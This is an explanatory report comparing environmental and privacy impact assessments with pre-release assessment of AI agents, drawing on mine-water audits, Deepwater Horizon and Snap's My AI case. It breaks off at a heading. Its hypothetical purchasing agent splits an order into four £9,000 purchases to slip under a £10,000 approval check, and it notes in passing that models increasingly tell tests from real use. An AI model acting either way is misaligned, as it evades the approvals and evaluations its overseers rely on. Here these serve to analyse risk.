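# Can impact assessments made before release anticipate the emergent behaviour of AI agents?

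## What would it mean for an assessment to anticipate an agent's behaviour?

An ex ante assessment is a structured study of the likely effects of a project or system before it goes ahead. The best-established form is the environmental impact assessment (EIA), in which specialists predict how a dam, road or mine will affect its surroundings before an authority decides whether to allow it. Privacy regulators later adopted the method for systems that handle personal data, and AI developers now use a related method for their models. Whether it can work for AI agents, which choose their own steps towards a goal, depends partly on how specific the predictions need to be. An assessor may correctly warn that an agent could waste its owner's money, yet have no idea how often this would happen or what steps would lead to it.

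### The steps of an assessment

The field's professional body is the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA). IAIA's *Principles of Environmental Impact Assessment Best Practice* (1999) define EIA as identifying, predicting, evaluating and mitigating the effects of a proposal before anyone takes the major decisions. Countries differ in the details, but for a new motorway the usual steps run as follows:

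- Screening: the authority decides whether the project needs an assessment, and how thorough a one.
- Scoping: officials, specialists and the public pick out the effects worth studying and set the terms of reference.
- Baseline: the assessors describe the area as it is, and as it would become without the motorway.
- Prediction: specialists forecast the effects of the project and of its alternatives. An acoustics expert, for instance, forecasts the noise.
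- Mitigation: planners change the design to avoid or reduce the harm, and compensate for it as a last resort.
- Decision: the authority reviews the written result, called an environmental impact statement, and then refuses the project or approves it with conditions.
- Follow-up: monitors watch what the motorway does once it is open.

What an assessment anticipates depends heavily on scoping, the stage that sets its terms of reference. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity's *COP 8 Decision VIII/28*, a set of voluntary guidelines from 2006, reviewers judge the finished statement against those terms, so an effect that nobody thought of during scoping can go unnoticed at every later step. Follow-up is the chance to catch it and to carry out a prediction audit, which compares what the assessors forecast with what happened. But in IAIA's *Impact Assessment Follow-up* (2022), the main purpose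 of follow-up is to help manage the project at hand, and learning how well the assessment performed is secondary.

### From environmental law to privacy and AI

*Environmental Impact Assessment* (Ortolano and Shepherd, 1995) traces modern impact assessment to the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). Federal agencies were then building dams, highways and power facilities with no duty to account for the damage, and the act required them to publish a detailed statement of the environmental effects before going ahead. By the early 1990s more than 40 countries had programmes of their own.

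The U.S. Code (2015) still required American agencies to provide a statement on "the environmental impact of the proposed action". The current text of the U.S. Congress' *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (2025) instead requires them to describe the "reasonably foreseeable" effects. When deciding how deep a review a project needs, an agency also does not have to commission new research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice and its cost and duration are not unreasonable. An agency can therefore meet its duty in full without anticipating every effect of a project.

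A privacy impact assessment (PIA) is a study of how a system may affect people's privacy. In *Privacy impact assessment*, Clarke (2009) traces the idea to environmental impact statements and to the "technology assessment" that an office of the US Congress practised from 1972 to 1995, and says it matured between 1995 and 2005. Clarke insists that a PIA be done in advance, and calls a check made afterwards a privacy audit. Clarke also explains why people began to speak of impact "assessments" instead of impact "statements". Where the law required only a document, a developer could produce one that glossed over the problems, and the communities affected by large projects had grown cynical.

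In AI, the assessment centres on tests of the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Under these frameworks, developers commonly begin with a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do at its best. They then add safeguards and analyse the risk that remains. These steps correspond to prediction, mitigation and the judgement of residual effects in an EIA. Developers usually publish the results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model. A few jurisdictions have started to make parts of this process compulsory.

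### What makes an agent different

A system with a fixed function can surprise its makers, but only within narrow limits. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, found moves that no one had taught it, but all of them were legal. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, with little human direction between steps. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of organising an overseas holiday. A person can use a language model for a narrow task such as drafting an email to a hotel, while an agent given the whole job breaks it into parts, makes a plan and carries out the bookings.

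*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out four properties by which agents differ: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much they can change in their surroundings), the complexity of their goals, and generality. Some of these depend on more than the model. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), autonomy depends on how somebody configures the system, and the tools determine what it can act on. In that paper's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive through a dedicated tool, through a browser if it has the user's login details, or by running code if it has the right access tokens. An assessor who looked only at the dedicated tool would miss the other two routes. The thing to assess is therefore the combination of model, tools, permissions and instructions, and customers often choose the last three after the developer has finished testing.

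### Three senses of emergent behaviour

Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody specified. The phrase covers at least three different things, and they call for different kinds of foresight.

One kind of emergence comes with scale, when new abilities appear as models grow. Models acquire these abilities from data during training, and Bengio and colleagues report substantial uncertainty about which ones will appear next. Growth here includes further training after the main run and the use of more computing power while a model answers. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from these two sources. A finished model can therefore do more later than it did in its tests if someone lets it work for longer.

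Emergence in use is behaviour that arises when a model is used with particular tools in a particular setting. The model may have no new ability, only a new opportunity. For example, an agent with a browser might find a password that an employee left in a shared file.

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines collective emergence as behaviour of a whole system that cannot be deduced from its single components, because it comes about through their interaction. The system can therefore produce a bad result even when each component behaves well. In the paper's imagined smart electricity grid, trading agents copy one another's trades and make prices swing, or settle into tacit collusion. Taken strictly, the definition means that no test of one agent alone could reveal such behaviour. But Darius and colleagues named herding and collusion before any such grid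 existed, by reasoning from scenarios and earlier research, which suggests that emergent behaviour can be foreseen to some degree.

### Three levels of anticipation

An assessment can anticipate harm from an agent's behaviour at three levels. It can name the kind of harm, estimate its likelihood and size, or foresee the path, which means describing the particular chain of steps that leads to it.

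A hypothetical company hands its purchasing to an agent that can search suppliers' catalogues, place orders and message staff. The company tells it to keep the warehouse stocked at the lowest unit price. A manager must approve any order above £10,000.

At the lowest level, naming, the assessors write that the agent may spend money without the required approval. They succeed if the agent later does so. If it instead shows one supplier a rival's confidential quotation to win a discount, and their list mentions only unapproved spending, they have failed even at naming the problem.

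Assessors can estimate the loss from an agent's breaches if they know how often breaches occur and what they cost. Suppose that the agent will place 20,000 orders a year, and that a trial suggests one order in 2,000 will breach the approval rule, at an average cost of £3,000. The expected loss is 20,000 × 1/2,000 × £3,000, or £30,000 a year from about ten breaches. Follow-up can test this forecast. Twelve breaches in a year would be consistent with it, but sixty would not. The forecast is weakest in assuming that breaches happen independently. An agent that finds a way round the rule may use it hundreds of times in a month, and the trial average would then be a poor guide to losses.

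The path to the breach starts with a supplier that gives a discount to anyone who buys 50,000 boxes, which would cost £36,000, and counts all orders within a month towards the total. The company's software checks the £10,000 limit one order at a time. The agent places four orders of £9,000 each and gets the discount without any manager seeing anything. The discount, the software check and the instruction to buy cheaply are each harmless alone, but together they produce the breach, which makes it a case of emergence in use. The assessors foresaw this path only if they wrote down something close to this sequence beforehand. An auditor might well have done so, since human buyers split orders too.

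Knowing the path lets the company make a precise repair by applying the limit to each supplier's monthly total. But the company could also have capped the agent's whole monthly budget, which would limit the loss whichever path the agent took. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on how societies manage new technology, describes a similar case in civilian nuclear power. Engineers found it hard to calculate every route to a serious accident, but everyone could name the outcome to avoid, and several redundant layers of protection kept the number of deaths low. It tends to be harder to recover when no one has named the harmful outcome in advance. The article's examples include refrigerant gases, which were found in the 1970s to destroy stratospheric ozone through a mechanism no one had identified before industry came to depend on them.

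Naming is also the easiest level at which to claim success. "The agent may cause financial loss" can hardly turn out false, and Ortolano and Shepherd cite surveys that found environmental predictions too vague to validate. A long enough list will also name almost everything. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate participants brainstorming the consequences of four AI products, which ranged from chatbot companions already on the market to a purely conceptual "death app". Thirty runs per product produced 86 to 110 consequences, which were reduced to between 27 and 47 distinct risks. Human experts named fewer risks, but raters judged them more likely. The study shows that this method can name a wide range of risks, but not how accurate it is, because the ratings are only opinions about the future. A fair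 test of anticipation needs a forecast that has a date and is specific enough to be wrong, along with a count of the warnings that did not come true.

### Where surprises turn up

An unexpected behaviour can be discovered in testing, in the developer's internal use, or after public release, and what it is evidence of depends on the stage.

Unexpected behaviour found in testing counts partly in favour of assessment because, even if the testers did not predict it, they found it while the developer could still act. Such a finding proves that the behaviour is possible, but it is a poor guide to how common the behaviour will be, because testers often build unusual situations on purpose and because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use.

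In internal use, an agent performs real tasks with real consequences. If it behaves unexpectedly, earlier checks missed something and harm may already have occurred, but the developer can still consider this when deciding on public release. However, staff tend to be more expert than typical users, and they may give an agent wider permissions than any customer would.

A surprise after release is the clearest sign that an assessment missed something, but it does not always mean the assessment was bad. Suppose an agent does something harmful once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who runs 1,000 independent and realistic tests has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing it. If customers then give the agent a million tasks, they should expect about ten cases. Assessors would have been right to say that their tests could not rule out rare failures, but not to declare the agent safe. The agent that failed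 may also differ from the one the developer tested, for example because a customer has since added a tool. Public cases are mostly anecdotes, since people report the failures they notice and the number of tasks that went well is seldom known.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting for evidence from real use makes a technology harder to control, a problem the British historian of science David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is young and easy to change, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. By the time those effects are plain, firms, jobs and habits have formed around it, so "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

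*Social Control of Technological Risks* accepts the tension but finds the stark version too pessimistic, because a new technology does not always cause harm in a new way. For example, the fumes from an untried industrial process consist of familiar chemicals, and specialists can predict where they will spread. The article is less optimistic about loosely defined technologies such as AI, where one name covers many different capabilities and the risks depend heavily on how people use them. Fröhling and colleagues also see the dilemma in AI impact assessments, which often focus on near-term risks because human judgement gets worse over longer horizons.

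Agents ease one side of the dilemma a little, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can alter it overnight, which is impossible with a dam. It cannot alter copies that others have downloaded. Customers still come to depend on an agent, as they do on other technologies. In the purchasing agent's first month, the company can easily switch it off but knows little about how it behaves. After two years the company knows its habits well, but the human buyers have left and the suppliers have rebuilt their catalogues around it. Collingridge put less trust in better forecasting than in keeping options open and making mistakes easy to correct, which for this company might mean keeping two of the buyers.

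## How accurate have environmental impact predictions been?

Environmental impact statements can be used to check whether Collingridge was right to distrust forecasting. American agencies have published them since the 1970s, and many of the mines, power stations and roads they describe now exist, so the predictions can be compared with the actual impacts. Few people have carried out such audits. Ahammed (2007), in *The Role of Monitoring and Auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Process*, calls monitoring and auditing two of the weakest areas of the process worldwide. Much of the evidence is therefore at least twenty years old, and it comes mainly from a few rich countries.

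### Audits of mixed projects

In *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000) extracted 865 predictions from the environmental statements of 28 British projects that had received planning permission. They visited the sites, interviewed people and read the documents to find out what had happened.

They could check only 488 of the predictions, and judged 383 of these accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. They could not check the other 377, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or ambiguous, or because of timing (for instance, a belt of young trees cannot hide a warehouse until the trees have grown).

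The success rate depends on whether it includes predictions that could not be checked. Of the 488 that could be checked, 383 (79 per cent) were right. Those 383 confirmed predictions are 44 per cent of all 865, but this is a harsh measure of skill because it counts every unchecked prediction as a failure. The true rate lies between 44 per cent, if every unchecked prediction was wrong, and 88 per cent, if every one was right.

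It is hard to say whether the unchecked predictions were more or less accurate than the rest. Assessors may write vaguely where they are unsure, in which case the 79 per cent figure overstates their accuracy. But developers may also skip monitoring where everyone expects no effect, and many of those predictions were probably correct.

An American audit published in 1987 scored vague forecasts as well as precise ones. It covered 239 forecasts from a representative cross-section of 29 impact statements. Relatively few were inaccurate, but only 30 per cent of the impacts were clearly close to what the assessors had forecast. Almost as many counted as accurate chiefly because the forecast was so vague.

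Suppose the assessors of a proposed reservoir predict "some decline" in the trout downstream. A fall of either 5 per cent or 60 per cent would confirm this forecast, so it doesn't help an angling club decide whether to object. But an auditor who counts only errors would rate these assessors above a team that forecast a 20 per cent fall when the actual fall was 35 per cent.

The Australian evidence is mixed. A 1991 study by R. C. Buckley reviewed 181 Australian statements and found their predictions less than 50 per cent accurate, according to Joanne Treweek, as relayed by *Who's assessing the assessments*, an article in the trade magazine Canadian Consulting Engineer. This may mean that fewer than half of the predictions came true, or that the measured effects differed greatly from the forecasts on average. *Environmental auditing*, Bailey and Hobbs's study of artificial waterways in Western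 Australia, found the accuracy encouraging, although missing monitoring data again prevented follow-up of many predictions. Since each audit used its own definition of accuracy, the percentages cannot show whether British assessors were better than American or Australian ones.

The audits' findings are more consistent on missed impacts, which were few. Wood and colleagues found only six unpredicted impacts across all 28 projects. The American audit found few inaccurate forecasts and even fewer unanticipated impacts. The Environment Institute of Australia and New Zealand (EIANZ), a professional body, likewise says in *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment* that assessors rarely miss an impact altogether but often overestimate or underestimate it.

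There are two reasons to discount this finding somewhat. The British statements contained about 31 predictions per project, and a long list is less likely to miss an impact. Developers also tend to monitor what the statement covers. If the assessors worried about noise and dust, the developer measures those, and a slow change in the groundwater may go unrecorded. Wood and colleagues reduced this problem by visiting sites and talking to people, but they could still have missed some impacts, so six is best read as a minimum.

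### Water pollution at American mines

*Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006) audits predictions of one kind of harm, water pollution from large American metal mines. Rock that contains sulphide minerals produces acid when air and water reach it, and the acid can carry metals such as copper and cadmium into streams and wells. Mining specialists know this process well, so assessors could easily identify the danger, and the audit tests whether they could judge its size.

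Kuipers and colleagues took about 16 months to get the documents. They identified 183 major mines that had operated since 1975, of which 137 had needed a review under NEPA, the American assessment law. They obtained 104 statements and shorter assessments covering 71 mines, and compared forecasts with measured water quality at 25. Such documents are not always so hard to get. Warnken and Buckley (1998), in *Scientific quality of tourism environmental impact assessment*, obtained all the assessment and monitoring documents for 170 of the 175 Australian tourism developments assessed between 1979 and 1993.

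The mine statements contain two types of forecast. The first describes the water quality to expect if the company takes no protective measures, and leans towards the worst case. The second assumes that mitigation will work as planned, for example that a plastic liner under the waste will keep acid out of the groundwater. With mitigation, nearly all the statements forecast acceptable water. One exception was the McLaughlin mine in California, where the assessors forecast problems even with mitigation. *Predicting Water Quality Problems at Hardrock Mines* (Septoff 2006), a summary for lay readers, gives the figure as 100 per cent, but only for mines where the water met the standards before mining began.

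Mining caused breaches of water quality standards at 19 of the 25 mines, or 76 per cent. Two more mines had breaches that may reflect the condition of the water before mining. The table compares the two types of forecast for the 19 mines.

| | Surface water | Groundwater |
|---|---|---|
| Mines with a breach caused by mining | 15 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Of these, low impact forecast without mitigation | 4 of 15 | 2 of 13 |
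| Of these, low impact forecast with mitigation | 11 of 15 | 10 of 13 |

The forecasts that ignored mitigation were more accurate. Maest, Kuipers and colleagues (2006) reached the same conclusion in *Predicted Versus Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mine Sites*, using a slightly different set of mines.

Mitigation failed at 16 of the 25 mines (64 per cent). At nine, a liner leaked, an embankment gave way or waste spilled. At four, mixing or separating the acid-forming rock did not neutralise or isolate it as planned. At three, the mitigation was inadequate, missing from the plan or never installed. At one, spreading waste water on land did not have the intended result. One mine is counted in two groups.

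A forecast of a mine's impact is harder to get right when it counts mitigation, because it then depends on equipment and how well people maintain it for decades, as well as on the rock, the rainfall and the distance to water. Suppose a mine stays clean only if a liner, a waste-sorting scheme and an embankment all work, and each has a 90 per cent chance of lasting. If the three fail independently, the chance that all of them last is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. An assessor who treats each measure as reliable will forecast a clean mine every time and be wrong in more than a quarter of cases.

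The first type of forecast has a smaller advantage than it appears to have in the table, though. Its three grades are low, moderate and high, and "moderate" is another vague word. At nine of the 13 mines that polluted groundwater, the assessors had rated the danger without mitigation as moderate, which would have been defensible whatever happened. Kuipers and colleagues call these groundwater forecasts only "somewhat more accurate".

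The assessors also misjudged the rock. Nine mines developed acid drainage, and at eight of them the assessors had underestimated or ignored the potential for it. Kuipers and colleagues found that 11 of the 25 mines had inadequate studies of the rock's chemistry. Some assessors had relied on samples that did not represent the rock the company later mined, and others had not waited for the results of slow leaching tests. At six mines the assessors had misjudged the water, for example by underestimating the size of storms or overestimating how much a stream would dilute the pollution.

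A crude rule based on location and rock type would have identified most of the mines that broke surface water standards. Of the 25 mines, 13 were close to surface water and had rock with a moderate or high potential to release acid or other contaminants. Eleven of these broke the standards, compared with four of the other 12. Assessors had predicted that ten of those 11 would meet the standards. Kuipers and colleagues derived the rule from the same 25 mines, so it still needs testing on others, but it uses only facts that a geologist could establish before digging starts.

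These findings need some care because Earthworks, an American group that campaigns against the damage done by mining, funded the publication. Septoff's summary for Earthworks openly criticises regulators and the industry. However, the measurements came from state agencies and later impact statements, so readers can check them. Staff of three federal agencies and some industry consultants also commented on drafts.

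The choice of mines is a more serious problem. Kuipers and colleagues picked them partly because their water data were easy to get, and mines with known pollution tend to have more data. They tried to correct for this by including mines without notable problems, and the 25 mines resemble the 71 in region and type of mining, though they include few copper mines. Even so, the sample cannot support Septoff's extension of the result to about 75 per cent of all major American mines. The audit's comparison of the two types of forecast is more reliable than its overall rate of pollution, because both types were made for the same mines.

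Errors of this kind can be expensive. Mining companies must usually deposit money to cover clean-up, and regulators base the amount largely on predicted water quality. Septoff gives the example of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado, where the clean-up has cost taxpayers more than $200 million, mostly for acid and cyanide releases that no one predicted when the company got its permit.

### Why forecasts lean towards approval

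American regulators can seldom approve a mine if its environmental impact statement forecasts a breach of water standards. Exceptions include breaches in the water that collects in the pit, which some states do not regulate as public water. A company therefore usually needs a forecast of compliance to get its mine approved, which explains why nearly all the statements contained one. This also limits what an audit can show, because it cannot count cases where assessors correctly forecast pollution and the company dropped the project before the mine was built.

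The rule can produce optimistic forecasts even if everyone is honest. For example, the first calculation for a mine might put copper in the stream at three times the legal limit. The company adds a liner, which lowers the forecast to one and a half times the limit, and then a water treatment plant, which lowers it to just below the limit. It stops there because further protection costs money and the permit no longer depends on it. If the true result is as likely to be above the forecast as below it, about half of the mines designed this way will break the standard. The 76 per cent in the audit is higher, which suggests that the forecasts were biased, that the sample contains too many troubled mines, or both.

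The way assessors get their work could bias their predictions. Septoff points out that American mining companies choose and pay the consultants who make the forecasts, and may comment on a forecast or reject it before the regulator sees it. Septoff says consultants who predict poor water quality are often not hired again. Septoff is an advocate and gives no figures, but the incentive is plain enough. EIANZ, which represents practitioners, notes that reports tend to avoid admitting uncertainty, partly from "a desire to appear confident".

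Assessors of projects other than American mines have also trusted mitigation to work. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 68 statements from British Columbia, California, Veracruz in Mexico, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand, most of them from 2012 to 2015. In about a fifth of the statements, assessors judged how serious each impact would be both before and after mitigation. They proposed mitigation for 447 significant impacts and concluded that 425 of them (95 per cent) would no longer be significant. The review found no statement that assessed both how effective the measures would be and how uncertain that effectiveness was. In a typical jurisdiction, 5 to 11 per cent of the measures came with phrases such as "where feasible", which left it unclear whether the developer would carry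 them out.

Singh and colleagues compared the statements with scientific practice and did not visit the finished projects, so they cannot say how many of the 425 judgements were wrong. They also acknowledge that the number of significant impacts may be low because the process screens out the worst projects early. But in one case they could test the assumptions directly against published science. Nine of the statements concerned mines at risk of acid drainage, which can last for decades or centuries after a mine closes. Only one of the nine covered a period in line with the research. Most covered no more than four years after closure, so a forecast of clean water could be right for the period covered but wrong later.

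Forecasts of benefits can also be wrong. *Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) audited the economic predictions for three coal mines in British Columbia, all in the habitat of endangered caribou. The mines delivered only 59 per cent of the forecast employment and 34 per cent of the forecast tax revenue. Three mines are a small sample, and both figures depend on the price of coal, which assessors don't control. But decision-makers often approve such projects because they judge that the benefits outweigh the harm, so overestimating the benefits favours approval, just as underestimating the harm does.

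### The Gulf of Mexico blowout

Audits of 25 or 30 ordinary projects will almost never include a disaster, but one disaster can do more harm than all the other errors combined. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling for BP in nearly 5,000 feet of water in the Gulf of Mexico, exploded and killed 11 workers. The blowout preventer, a safety device that should have sealed the well, could not be activated, according to Zellmer, Mintz and Glicksman. Nearly five million barrels of oil escaped over 86 days.

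The well had gone through environmental review. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2010 Oil Spill* describes several reviews under NEPA by the Minerals Management Service, the federal agency then in charge of offshore drilling, at each stage of offshore development. The legal commentary *New NEPA procedures for offshore drilling* (Legal Planet, 2010) criticises the agency for "shoddy estimates of the likelihood and magnitude of a catastrophic spill", and blames five other federal bodies for not challenging them. Officials had routinely accepted assurances that a blowout was unlikely. They had therefore considered a large spill, but judged that the probability and likely size were too small to affect their decisions.

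Houck (2011), in *Worst Case and the Deepwater Horizon Blowout*, argues that three statutes, including NEPA, should have led the authorities to anticipate the blowout, because the rules under each required someone to consider the worst case.

The way the agency divided up its reviews made the risk easier to overlook. It relied on "tiering", in which officials first study a whole region or drilling programme, then refer back to that study instead of repeating it when they review a single well. This saves work, and offshore drilling law encourages it because, as Legal Planet explains, the key decisions come at the programme and lease-sale stages. *CEQ, DOI launch joint review of NEPA procedures at MMS* (Snow, 2010) mentions reports that BP had requested and received a categorical exclusion for the well itself. Such an exclusion exempts a class of actions from the full impact statement because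 the agency considers them normally harmless.

Tiered reviews can miss the risk of a rare disaster, as some invented figures show. Suppose that each well has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a catastrophic blowout. The official who reviews one well can reasonably call the risk remote. Over a programme of 1,000 similar wells, however, the chance of at least one such blowout is about 18 per cent. Whoever approves the programme has to calculate this combined risk and use a realistic spill size. If the programme study assumes a spill one-hundredth as large as the one that could happen, the study and every later review that relies on it will underestimate the expected damage by a factor of 100.

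After the spill, the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversees how agencies apply NEPA, examined these procedures. According to the Environmental News Network, the council found that the agency's use of tiering was not transparent and had caused confusion about whether it had studied the impacts sufficiently. The council's *Report Regarding the Minerals Management Service's National Environmental Policy Act Policies* (2010) did not judge the substance of the reviews, because of what a White House statement calls "the complexities of pending and future litigation". The report is therefore better evidence of how the agency organised its paperwork than of why its estimates were so low.

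A single blowout cannot prove that the estimated probability was wrong, since unlikely events happen. The size of the spill is stronger evidence of error, because engineers can estimate how much oil an uncontrolled well might release without knowing how often wells fail. A typical prediction audit would miss the importance of this, because it would score "a major spill is unlikely" as one of dozens of forecasts, with the same weight as a forecast about traffic near the port.

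### Bounded projects

Assessors have done well at naming the kinds of harm and much less well at estimating their likelihood and size. The audits contain little about the third level of anticipation, the path to the harm. The closest evidence comes from the mine statements, where assessors knew that acid could reach a stream through a damaged liner but still treated the liner as sound.

Assessors' success at naming impacts owes much to the kinds of project they assess. A mine stays in one place and extracts a known metal by one of a few standard methods, so its assessors can draw on what earlier mines did to rivers. Housing estates and bypasses are even more familiar. The assessors also know the design, and a major change to it will often need a new permit. A competent team can therefore write most of its list of impacts before visiting the site, and then concentrate on the local details.

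Even with these advantages, they have had little chance to improve their estimates of how large an impact will be. Kuipers and colleagues found no earlier document that compared the forecasts for an American mine with its actual water quality. Septoff contrasts this with weather forecasters, who constantly check their models against the weather that follows. For thirty years, mining consultants could use the same methods at one mine after another without learning how accurate their earlier forecasts had been.

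An AI agent lacks most of the features that made it easy to name the kinds of harm in advance. The purchasing agent in the earlier example has no fixed site, its owner can give it a new tool in an afternoon without applying for permission, and its assessors have few older agents of the same kind to learn from. They should therefore expect to miss more kinds of harm than the six that Wood and colleagues found in 28 projects. The errors about mitigation arose because the people who wanted approval also supplied the forecast, and because no one had to show that a safeguard worked before counting on it. Both causes could also affect forecasts about AI agents. A software company that tests its own spending limit and then reports that the limit has removed the risk is in much the same position as the mining company with its liner.

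## Have privacy impact assessments foreseen privacy harms?

Privacy assessments usually cover software, which its owner can change after approval, so their record might be a closer guide to AI agents than that of environmental assessments for mines and bypasses. But there is much less evidence on whether their predictions were right. Auditors have compared hundreds of environmental predictions with what happened, whereas research on privacy assessments is mostly about how organisations carry them out. Regulators' files on particular cases help a little, because they show what assessors wrote down and when.

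### What European law requires

The best-known legal form of PIA is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Article 35 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, makes it compulsory for some uses of personal data, and the UK has kept the rule in its own law. The duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. It must carry out a DPIA before it starts if the work is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The article singles out three cases:

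- automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
- large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records or criminal convictions
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places.

A DPIA must contain at least a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes, an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes, an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and the measures the controller plans to take against those risks. The description is hard to write for an AI agent that chooses its own steps. The risk assessment is a forecast, and so is the list of measures, because it assumes that they will work. The article sets no standard of precision for either.

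Under Article 36, the controller must consult the regulator beforehand if the DPIA shows that the risk would be high without mitigation. Read literally, this covers even projects whose safeguards would make them safe. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes the narrower view in its *Statement in response to media enquiries about the Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2020) that organisations have to consult it only about high risks they cannot mitigate. The ICO can then give advice, but "it is not an approval process".

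The regulator has eight weeks to give its advice and can take six more for a complex case. Rating the remaining risk as "high" can therefore mean a wait of 14 weeks or longer, which gives an assessor a reason to rate it "medium" instead. American mining companies faced a similar threshold, and nearly all their forecasts fell on the side that suited the companies.

After the system is running, the controller must, where necessary and at least when the risk changes, review whether the processing still matches the DPIA. That is different from checking whether the DPIA's predictions came true. Suppose a clinic introduces a booking app and predicts in its DPIA that patients will trust it. If half of them then stop telling their doctor how much they drink, the clinic may still be handling their data exactly as the DPIA describes. Article 35 also does not require the clinic to publish the DPIA,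 so outsiders may never learn what the clinic predicted.

### Research on assessments in practice

Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues reviewed research on how PIAs, including DPIAs, work in real settings (*Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild*, 2024). They searched four databases in November 2023 and found 746 records. They ended up with 45 studies after removing duplicates and purely theoretical papers and following up citations.

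Thirty of the 45 contained original research. Of these, 28 used qualitative methods such as interviews, focus groups and case studies, and four used surveys (two did both). Most of the qualitative studies did not properly describe how the researchers had collected or analysed their data. The surveys mostly questioned whoever was easy to reach. The exception was a 2013 survey sent to the data protection authorities of the 27 EU member states. Seventeen replied, but the survey mainly asked for their opinions.

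The most commonly reported benefit was help in complying with the law and dealing with regulators. Practitioners also reported that PIAs made developers justify the data they collected and exposed problems while the design was still easy to change. Several studies credited PIAs with protecting people from harm, but their evidence was that assessors had identified threats and chosen controls, which does not show that the threats were real or that the controls worked.

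Several of the failings would make an assessment a poor forecast. Some organisations carried out the PIA after settling the design, or filled it in as a formality and, in practitioners' words, "put it on a shelf". Others worried more about risks to the company than about risks to its customers. Assessors tended to overlook events outside the normal running of a system, such as the police gaining access to its data. They also had trouble with new technologies that people might use in unplanned ways.

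As in mining, forecasters usually depend on the organisation that wants the project. Privacy assessors told researchers that their livelihood depended on pleasing whoever paid them. One described tension over the final wording of reports because clients wanted to hide the main problems so that critics could not use them. A study based on interviews with Dutch data protection officers found little or no auditing of completed PIAs.

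These are reasons to expect errors, but they don't show how many there were. None of the studies that Iwaya and colleagues describe compares the harms an assessment predicted with the harms that followed, and a limited search elsewhere found no study that does. Practitioners disagree about whether PIAs work, and Iwaya and colleagues treat the question as open.

### Snap's My AI chatbot

In 2023 the American company Snap added My AI, a chatbot that used a language model from OpenAI, to its messaging app, Snapchat. Snap began considering the idea in January, dated its first DPIA 24 February, released My AI to paying subscribers three days later, and opened it to all UK users on 19 April. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes five successive versions of the DPIA in detail that the public rarely gets.

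The first four versions of Snap's assessment listed the risks in a table, with one-word ratings and no reasons. The ICO called this risk assessment "cursory". Snap said its detailed analysis was in separate internal documents, so it may have assessed the risks better than the table suggests.

Even the thin versions warned that the risks to users in general would be "compounded" for those aged 13 to 17, and rated harm to this group as probable and significant. But the two versions that Snap wrote before the February and April releases contained no extra measures for children. Between 1 March and 18 April, more than a third of My AI's daily users were aged 13 to 17.

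All four versions also recorded the risk to teenagers as still high after mitigation, and as "accepted". Snap should therefore have consulted the ICO before launch, but it did not. Snap said it had judged the risk to be medium, and that someone had entered the wrong rating, which the team then copied into later versions. The ICO accepted this, but remarked on how long the mistake had lasted in a process that Snap called rigorous. An auditor using only the documents to check Snap's forecasts would have scored a rating that Snap says was an error.

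Snap also changed one of the safeguards that the DPIA relied on. The first three versions of the DPIA cited a notice telling first-time users of My AI not to share confidential or sensitive information. In May 2023 Snap moved this advice to a support page, where it stayed until December. The DPIAs gave no reason for the move. Meanwhile, users were giving the chatbot sensitive information, including their ethnic origin and sexual orientation.

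The ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023) announced a provisional finding that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks before launch, particularly those to children. The ICO proposed to make Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it had produced a proper DPIA. Snap submitted the fifth version of its DPIA on 22 November, nearly nine months after the first release. It covered seven risks, including misleading answers and the exposure of people whom users mentioned in conversation, and included a separate analysis for teenagers. For each risk, Snap gave reasons for its ratings and explained why it had rejected other safeguards.

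The ICO accepted the fifth version and closed the case without a final ruling on whether the earlier versions had broken the law. The ICO (2024) still called its investigation a "warning shot for industry".

Snap's assessment was thin at launch and became adequate only after the ICO intervened. The case does not show whether the assessment's predictions were wrong, because the ICO did not examine that. The legal test, which the decision takes from a 2019 High Court judgment, is whether the controller used "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration", so a careful forecast can pass even if it proves badly mistaken.

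One prediction in the fifth version was specific enough to check. Snap expected people to be, if anything, more tentative about sharing information with My AI than with older services such as search engines. The ICO took no position on whether this was right. Snap could have tested it by sampling queries to My AI and to Snapchat's own search function, and comparing the share of each that revealed sensitive information such as an illness. If the share was higher for My AI, Snap had underestimated how much sensitive data it would hold.

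### Test and Trace in England

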